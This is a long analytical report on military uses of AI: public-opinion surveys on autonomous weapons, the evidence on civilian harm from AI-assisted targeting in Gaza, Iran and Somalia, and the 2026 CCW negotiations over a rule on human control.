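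Responsibility mattered less to respondents than the philosophical debate suggests. Telling them that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. The study found only limited evidence that people who cared more about human dignity were more opposed to the autonomous drone. These results make it less likely that Rosert and Sauer's advice to campaign on dignity would win over Americans who have heard that the machine is safer. They don't refute the arguments about responsibility or dignity, since most people could be overlooking something important.

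The result helps Arkin's side politically, because it suggests that the public would accept autonomy that demonstrably spared civilians. It is not evidence that autonomy does spare them, because respondents were told that the machine was more accurate, which a real force would struggle to establish. Respondents also had to pick a drone and could not reject the strike, so an antimilitarist could fairly say that the design left out the view that it is wrong to bomb a village at all.

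About a third of respondents still chose the piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some may not have believed the figures. The others apparently thought that having a person decide was worth additional civilian deaths. Heyns and other defenders of the dignity argument also have to accept that trade-off.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports the Prague group's later experiment in four countries. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, Americans, Brazilians, Germans and Chinese responded similarly to information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

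### Six uses of AI in nine countries

Autonomous weapons are only a small part of what armed forces do with AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries in early 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses, three lethal and three non-lethal, with different degrees of automation. The scale ran from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), with a midpoint of 4. The table shows the average ratings for three of the countries and how strongly people agreed with a general statement about machines.

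| Use or statement | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
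| A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 |
| *Machines should never decide about life and death without human control* | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 |

The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average score fell below the midpoint only in Britain. People were much more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes, which is roughly what Habsora and Maven do. In these three countries it scored nearly as high as AI that controls drones to jam the enemy's communications. The public doesn't appear to share the alarm of researchers who think that decision support already threatens human control.

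The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. British respondents agreed very strongly that machines must never decide about life and death without human control, yet they gave an average rating of 3.89 to a system that does this. Wording probably explains part of the gap. "Life and death" draws attention to the victim, while a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds like protection, and some respondents may have pictured it shooting at missiles or empty vehicles. The two averages also come from partly different people, since 934 of the 1,000 British respondents gave an answer about the principle but only 767 did about the defence system.

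Of the attitudes the researchers examined, a belief that AI benefits society was most strongly associated with support for the six uses as a whole. With other attitudes held constant, a person who scored one point higher on that belief scored 0.45 higher on support. The difference was 0.17 for a hawkish view of military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to overall support, though it was clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system.

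People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more in favour of its military use. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that respondents may fear falling behind an enemy that has it. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any survey statement, which would make unrelated attitudes appear related. The survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show whether any of them causes another.

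The link with hawkishness gives some support to antimilitarists' claim that the argument about AI is partly an argument about war. But the public, on average, finds most military uses of AI fairly appropriate, which is not very encouraging for antimilitarists.

### The dictates of public conscience

Surveys of this kind may be useful in legal arguments because of the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It also appears in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty covers the case. No treaty specifically regulates AWS, so opponents argue that using them against the public's wishes would violate the clause.

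Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do. Some think it only reminds states that a gap in the treaties doesn't free them from customary law, while others think it allows public conscience to make a weapon unlawful by itself. As *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes, appeals to public conscience have helped to start negotiations on banning other weapons, and this may be the clause's main practical value.

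Even on the broad reading, an opinion poll is doubtful evidence of conscience. "Conscience" suggests a settled moral judgement, but many respondents are probably thinking about autonomous weapons for the first time. The Prague experiments show that a sentence about accuracy can reverse the majority's preference. The original answers still have some value, since people who reject a weapon because they think it will kill more civilians are making a moral judgement. But they are objecting to inaccurate weapons, so their answers wouldn't support a ban on accurate ones.

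The same finding weakens Sparrow's argument that convention makes it contemptuous to send a robot to kill. If most Americans would choose the robot once they believed it was safer for civilians, it is harder to claim that they see its use as contemptuous. Asaro's version of the dignity argument is less vulnerable to this finding because he doesn't base it on what most people think. A majority can be wrong about how to treat an enemy, and often has been in wartime.

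The most stable result in these surveys is agreement with the general principle, which averaged above 6 out of 7 in Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Diplomats could reasonably cite it as support for a rule that keeps people in control of lethal force. It is much less useful for settling the details, such as whether a person must choose each target or only the area and the time limit, because respondents who endorse the principle also give middling ratings to a system that breaks it. The nine-country survey also left out Ukraine and other countries at war, so few of the people whose conscience it measured live where these weapons are used.

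## Whether AI in targeting has reduced harm to civilians

Israel and the United States have used targeting software in large bombing campaigns, so there is some evidence of what happened to civilians. It helps to split the harm into two parts:

total harm to civilians = number of strikes × average harm per strike

If software halves the harm per strike and the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Harm per strike would have to fall by two-thirds for total harm to stay the same.

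People who expect machines to spare civilians, such as Arkin, mostly argue about harm per strike. Hovd and Cortright worry more about the number of strikes. Both sides can be right about the same war, because harm per strike can fall while the number of strikes rises. The two are also linked, because staff who prepare more targets a day have less time to check each one.

More strikes don't always mean more harm to civilians, since an army might bomb more but shell less, or win sooner. A fair comparison would set the harm to civilians against the harm the same force would have done in the same war without the software, which nobody can observe directly.

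### Gaza

The Israeli army has reportedly used three systems together: Habsora ("the Gospel") to identify buildings and other sites as targets, Lavender to identify suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" to alert operators when a targeted man has arrived at a location, often his home.

Little of this is on the record except the figures that former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi gave for Habsora and the army's confirmation that it uses automatic tools to produce targets.

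Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whom +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed in 2024. According to these officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's output, found about 10 per cent of it wrong, and used the system anyway. They said that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

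The army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were describing what reviewers did rather than the rules, so such directives may well exist. A log of how long reviewers spent on each name would help settle the matter.

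If the officers' figures are right and apply to all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At three minutes a name, a dozen officers could have finished in about a month, so a lack of staff doesn't seem to explain a 20-second review. Even three minutes, though, is far too short to build a case against someone.

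The error rate also leaves out most of the civilians at risk, because it measures only whether the marked man belonged to an armed group and doesn't count the children at home with him. "Where's Daddy?" can increase the harm per strike even when it works perfectly, because a man is easy to find at home and his family is usually there too. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, describes a similar problem with American night strikes.

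The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to the Israeli military's own data, 83 per cent of the Palestinians Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. The calculation compares the number of fighters named as dead in a military database with the total death toll, so it counts any dead fighter not named there as a civilian. Even with a generous allowance for this, the share is very high. The Arab Reform Initiative thinks AI contributed by speeding up attacks, but it also blames Israel's older approaches to intelligence and the amount of civilian harm that commanders were willing to accept.

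The Israeli army changed its pace, its limits on civilian harm and its use of software in the same war, so the effects of each are hard to separate. The evidence from Gaza gives good reason to think that software helped the army find more targets, but no reason to think that it lowered civilian harm per strike.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, a Californian television station.

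The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so parts of the story depend on unnamed officials. The New Indian Express summarises a September report by Bloomberg, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises one by the Los Angeles Times.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Between 2013 and 2016 a wall appears that separates the school from a Revolutionary Guards compound. | Satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International |
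| In 2019 an analyst notes changes at the site, using a tool with no link to the main target database. | Press accounts of the inquiry |
| Staff review the site several times, but nobody corrects the database. | Press accounts of the inquiry |
| Talks with Iran collapse, and planners have only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. | Unnamed officials |
| Maven recommends the site as a target. | Bloomberg's account |
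| Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the target and remain confident that it is military. | Unnamed officials |

The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The school had its own website and social media accounts, so anyone could have found better information online than the planners had.

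The first accounts blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who thought the compound was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

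Bloomberg reported in September that AI had also played a role. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

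These accounts can be reconciled, because the officials explained in March where the mistake came from and in September why nobody caught it. The staff seem to have made an error of omission, a kind of automation bias that the experiments with aircraft pictures did not test. If Palantir is right that Maven wasn't meant to check the intelligence, the staff were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist. Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such a check was feasible but doesn't prove that the earlier software was defective.

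According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon had cut another safeguard, Central Command's civilian-harm team, from ten people to one, and no member of the team looked at the Minab site before the strike.

The strike might have happened without any AI. The wrong entry was older than Maven, and in 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government blamed partly on outdated maps. But a faster pace can turn a few bad entries into many bad strikes. If, to use an invented figure, 1 per cent of the entries on a target list were outdated in a way that would get civilians killed, striking more targets in the same time would tend to produce more of those strikes.

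| Process | Calculation | Bad entries that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Staff prepare 250 targets and catch nine bad entries in ten | 250 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Software helps them prepare 1,000, but in their hurry they catch only six in ten | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 | 4 |
| They prepare 1,000, and other software checks the entries so that only one in fifty gets through | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.2 |

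In the second case, four times as many strikes produce sixteen times as many disasters. In the third, the force attacks just as many targets and makes slightly fewer mistakes than in the slow process. So Albergotti may be right that AI could have prevented the strike, though only if someone had given it that task. He also accepts that automation could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale".

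The United States has been slow to explain the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in July that the government had still not directly accepted blame. An official told KEYT that the findings had reached Central Command in April, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The US inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

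### Somalia before and after Maven

For Somalia there is at least a comparison over time. American special forces began using Project Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that month with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike and the changes in the table are calculated from those figures.

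| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

Both the number of strikes and the average number of civilians killed per strike rose. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

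The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, that rise could easily have happened by chance. The increase in total strikes from 64 to 153 is much too large to be chance, but it has possible causes other than AI.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened these rules. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the armed forces came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without Maven's software. Researchers could look separately at the strikes carried out under the looser rules before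 Maven arrived, though there may be too few to show much.

The death toll also depends on which strikes are counted. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions since 2007 killed at least 91 civilians. Shabibi's comparison has at least 104 in only four of those years, so it presumably includes strikes that Airwars links to the United States less firmly. Much of the data from before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If Airwars found a larger share of the deaths than the Bureau had, some of the increase would come from better recording.

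Official figures can't replace these counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". According to Bot Mutiny, the published article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

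Nobody outside the armed forces knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Manson writes that Maven's first models correctly recognised fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent, but these figures are not specific to Somalia. Such errors might have caused wrongful strikes, or crews might have noticed them and ignored the software.

Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair. The Intercept published his analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a title that suggests more than the figures can support. The figures count against the claim that AI targeting makes war much safer for civilians, because an improvement large enough to outweigh all other factors would probably have shown up in them. They don't rule out a small benefit or show that Maven caused any of the deaths.

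### A person approved it

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, on the night American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, three farm workers were driving home through the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Manson, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the workers. The third, who gave his name as Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

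Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not have learned from an image of it that the people inside were on their way home from an olive press. Without the software, he might not have known about the vehicle at all, and the strike might not have happened.

People approved attacks in Barisha, in Minab and, by the officers' account, in Gaza without having checked the most important fact. The commander in Barisha apparently had little time. The reviewers of Lavender's names reportedly checked whether the target was male instead. In Minab, several groups reviewed the target, but they all started from the same old record.

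Repeated reviews add little if they all rely on the same source. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a building is a school. If they work from separate evidence, all five miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If they all trust the same database entry, all five miss it half the time, as often as a single reviewer would. Bode and Watts asked for an operator who can check the system's choice against another source, and a rule that only requires a person's approval would not have given the Minab reviewers a second source.

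These cases suggest that human review of a decision support system's output before a strike protects civilians only if the reviewer has time and information that doesn't come from the system.

### What a fair comparison would need

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Maven software supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in the war in Iran. There were far more strikes than in Somalia, but there is no comparison group. To test whether Maven reduced harm to civilians, a study would need similar strikes with and without it, under the same rules of engagement.

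Armed forces could test whether a new targeting system reduces civilian harm by giving it to some headquarters a year before others. Researchers would compare how the number of strikes and the harm per strike changed in each group. For every strike, they would need a record of what the software did, how long people reviewed the target and how much civilian harm the rules allowed. Investigators of civilian deaths should not know which strikes used the software, and they should talk to local witnesses as well as watch the military's video.

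Such records seem possible. Airwars reports that when it and The Independent asked about a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed a young man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". If investigators can establish this for one strike, staff could presumably record it for all of them. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, says in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that states have a responsibility to know.

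The study would have to be fairly large. If one strike in seven harms civilians, as in Somalia before Maven, and software halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 290 strikes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Deaths are harder to compare than harmful strikes, because a single disaster can dominate the total even over thousands of strikes. By the UN mission's count, the Minab strike alone raises the average for the war by more than one death per hundred American strikes.

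Rare disasters are easier to study in an exercise. Testers could take a list of several hundred real sites and add some schools and clinics with outdated military labels. Two teams would review the list, one with the software and one without, and the testers would count how many of the added schools and clinics each team approved as targets. They would then repeat the exercise with less time per target. The results would show whether the software helps people catch a mistake like the one in Minab.

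Evaluators should test software that looks for targets separately from software that looks for reasons not to attack. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised targeting systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets, not to limit civilian harm. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, says that AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties, provided that people remain accountable. An automatic comparison of target lists with public maps, which some targeting experts proposed after Minab, would be a good tool to test first because it could reduce the harm per strike without adding targets to the list.

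## Whether states can agree on a rule about human control

An armed force can decide by itself to check its target lists against public maps, but a rule for all armed forces needs the consent of other states. In the main talks on autonomous weapons, any one state can block such a rule.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a formal objection from one state blocks a proposal even if the other 127 want it. This rule also keeps the big military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them.

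A group of governmental experts (GGE), which in practice consists of national delegations, has led the work since 2017. Bruun and colleagues explain that its task for 2024 to 2026 was to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he kept revising as delegations argued over it.

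### What counts as an autonomous weapon

China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to drop it. They argued that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, and that if the word stayed, a state could claim that the rules don't cover a munition that only injures people or destroys lorries. To get round the dispute, the ICRC suggested adding that a weapon still meets the definition if its use kills nobody.

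States also disagreed about the word "identify", which India, Japan and Singapore wanted in the definition alongside "select" and "engage". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored "identify" in the draft of 18 December 2025 and added a sub-paragraph for states that thought the word made the definition too narrow.

The group finally agreed on a "working characterization" in September. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that any system with the described capability counts when someone uses it, which suggests that a weapon would count even if it killed nobody.

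He also explained an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. The exception doesn't apply if the system selects what to attack from a class of targets. So the characterisation doesn't seem to cover a munition that can attack only the three lorries its pilot has marked. It does cover one that can attack any military lorry in a valley, apparently even when the pilot marks the lorries herself.

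This approach is sensible for weapons with several modes, since outsiders rarely know which mode a crew used. It also covers many air defences that armed forces have owned for decades. States can accept that more easily if the rules restrict such weapons instead of banning them.

### Whether the law already requires control

The chair offered "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise between states that demanded "meaningful human control" and states that thought the human role should depend on the circumstances. Most states endorsed it in 2025. They liked that it included both control and judgment, because an officer needs judgment to decide whether a strike would be proportionate and control to keep the strike within the limits she has set.

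States did not agree on the term's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) already implicitly requires such control and judgment. The United States answered that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to comply with the law but not existing legal requirements. An officer who launches a weapon without this control breaks the law today if Austria is right. If the United States is right, she breaks it only if she violates another duty, such as taking precautions, and her government may choose other ways to comply. In the December 2025 draft, the chair moved the term from the section on existing law to the section on specific rules for autonomous weapons, which fits the American reading better.

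In the last week of talks, the wording changed to "control and human judgment". This matters because "human" now describes only the judgment. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the arguments. Israel said the old phrase suggested that someone must control the system continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new word order only because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

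The ICRC's position was closer to Britain's than campaign slogans suggest. It said that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. SIPRI's researchers have long argued much the same. The ICRC and Canada disagreed about the practical measures in the text, which resembled those in the ICRC's joint report with SIPRI. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada didn't think that states were already obliged to take these measures, or that they had to take all of them together.

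Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Bode and Watts predicted this kind of argument. Their claim that practice creates norms had few supporting cases in which a state used existing kinds of weapon to decide what a new rule may demand, and Singapore's objection comes close to being one. Singapore was right that the proposal would have been hard to apply to missile defence, but the states could have made an exception for it and kept the stricter rule for weapons that search for people or vehicles.

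### The two-tier approach

More and more states support a two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL and restrict all others.

The first tier risks being circular, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use. It adds something only if states specify which weapons they mean or ban their manufacture. The 18 December version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), included a rule against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring such weapons. In September 2026 the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacturing. According to a second United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

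The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate the law. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would have limited the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while, which a weapon might still treat as a target after it returns to civilian use.

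SIPRI did some of the preparatory work for this structure. Its 2023 study of what IHL permits, prohibits and requires provided questions that states could use to sort weapons into tiers, and Bruun's 2024 report looked for what the tiers might contain. Researchers also had direct access to the delegates. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a SIPRI briefing with the Canadian defence department in March, and four early-morning workshops in the final week at which UNIDIR took delegates through its scenarios. It is hard to tell how much this work influenced the text. The delegates had plenty of legal analysis, and the most important deletions came from states that knew the arguments well.

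### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September 2026. The adoption is dated 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It also lists what the group removed and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The table shows what happened to five provisions from earlier drafts.

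| Subject | Earlier draft | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment" |
| Manufacture | States refrain from making or acquiring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Gone by 3 September |
| Technical standards | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Gone; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
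| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature | Gone by the July 2026 draft |
| Ethics | A reference to ethical considerations | Gone from the final report |

The technical standards were removed very late. They were still in the chair's draft of 3 September, although he acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard them as agreed terms of IHL. Losing "reliability" matters a good deal in practice, because a commander can't foresee how many buses her munition will misidentify as lorries unless someone has measured its errors.

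The report still has some value, because Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all accepted its description of autonomous weapons and its statement that people must exercise judgment over them. But Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard, and that it doesn't want the group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty. Other states may read the text the same way without saying so.

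### Five days in November

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention said they were ready to negotiate. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in support, including 70 parties, about 55 per cent of the convention's membership. In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which, according to an ICRC statement in Anews, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. These totals aren't quite comparable, because a state can favour negotiating an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

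The Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia stalled it on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, describes how the main proposal then changed.

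1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline, which campaigners had also asked for.
2. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
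4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would bind anyone.
5. Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

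The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the hours spent on it suggest, because delegates will argue over a draft either way. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" seems worse, since the mandate no longer indicates what the instrument should do. But even the original proposal, which the majority failed to get accepted, would not have guaranteed them a treaty, because Russia and the United States could still have blocked it under the consensus rule.

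### The objections of Russia and the United States

Both countries explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no convincing arguments for additional precautionary restrictions or bans, and said the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. It called human control important for compliance with IHL, but said that each state should decide its forms and methods.

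Russia therefore accepts the principle but rejects a common standard. The claim about reduced harm is the same as Arkin's, but it omits the tests he thought the weapons would have to pass. It could justify an exception for a weapon that had passed those tests, but it is a poor reason to reject limits on weapons that nobody has tested properly.

The United States praised the September report and asked for more time. It wanted further work on how existing rules apply to these weapons, and on when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions and specialist subgroups, and suggested that states voluntarily share how they carry out their legal duties.

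These gaps are real, and France, which was open to negotiations, named some of them too. The question about modifications matters because a supplier may retrain a weapon's software after the legal review. Austria replied that another mandate only for discussion wouldn't settle anything. The history of the talks mostly supports Austria. States had discussed predictability and reliability for years and then removed them in the last two days, so lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

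India was among the other states that objected. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different security conditions. But a country in danger may still accept rules. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among those that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

### What each view would count as success

People who hold the six views want different things from a rule, so they would judge the same outcome differently.

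| View | What would count as success | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines must not decide to kill people | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No ban, and no mention of ethics |
| Law and responsibility require human control | A binding duty to foresee and limit a weapon's effects | Agreement in general terms, not binding |
| Control is already being lost in practice | Minimum standards for operators that cover existing weapons | Wording that most existing practice could probably satisfy |
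| Soldiers' moral judgement needs protection | Duties on training, workload and feedback | Not a main subject of the talks |
| Autonomy can spare lives | Freedom to use weapons that pass demanding tests | Freedom, but no agreed standard of reliability |
| The problem is war itself | Fewer wars and arms programmes, with a ban as a partial gain | Neither |

The legal view came closest to prevailing, as expected in a forum that deals with humanitarian law. Supporters of autonomy gained less than it might appear. No new rule stops states from using these weapons, but anyone defending them on humanitarian grounds needs proof that they work, and the experts removed the wording that could have required that proof.

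Antimilitarists have engaged with the talks. WILPF's disarmament programme reports on them in detail, for example in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026). For a pacifist, a limit that protects some civilians is worth having even if the convention can do nothing about the decision to go to war.

### How anyone could check compliance

Older arms control agreements mostly limit things inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers. Two loitering munitions can look identical even if only one has software that chooses its own targets, and an army can install that software after the inspectors leave. Because the new characterisation depends on capability, inspectors would probably need to examine or test the software. Türkiye has stated that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data.

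States have found it easiest to agree on human judgment, but it is the hardest thing to verify because no log can show whether the person who launched a munition thought about the attack. Limits on the area and duration of an attack would be easier to check, since a munition's log can show whether it stayed within them. Testers could also use dummies to see whether a sample munition attacks people, though a state could load a different target profile in wartime.

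The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed would build some trust. A government might describe how it reviews new weapons, or what it teaches commanders about the weapons' limits. It would be much less likely to disclose cases where those procedures failed, so outsiders would still need logs that an independent auditor could sample.

A treaty can be useful even if compliance can't be fully verified. The Ottawa Treaty on landmines relies heavily on states' own annual reports, while campaigners monitor compliance from outside. Autonomous weapons would be harder to monitor, because a mine in the ground is itself evidence, while the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or software chose its target.

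### Why decision support falls outside

Software such as Habsora or Maven only recommends targets, so it falls largely outside the Geneva text, however briefly people look at its recommendations.

The exception for a "specific group of targets" could widen this gap. Suppose software proposes 50 vehicles as targets, an officer approves the list in ten minutes, and munitions that can attack only those vehicles carry out the strikes. The officer has formally determined the group, so the munitions may not count as autonomous weapons, although software did most of the choosing. A state could object that a ten-minute approval doesn't amount to "determining" the group, but the chair's explanation doesn't specify how much thought the word requires.

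Article 36 (2025) noticed a related problem in an earlier draft, which described an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of functions. That wording could imply that all the functions must be in one physical unit, but one machine may find the target and another attack it.

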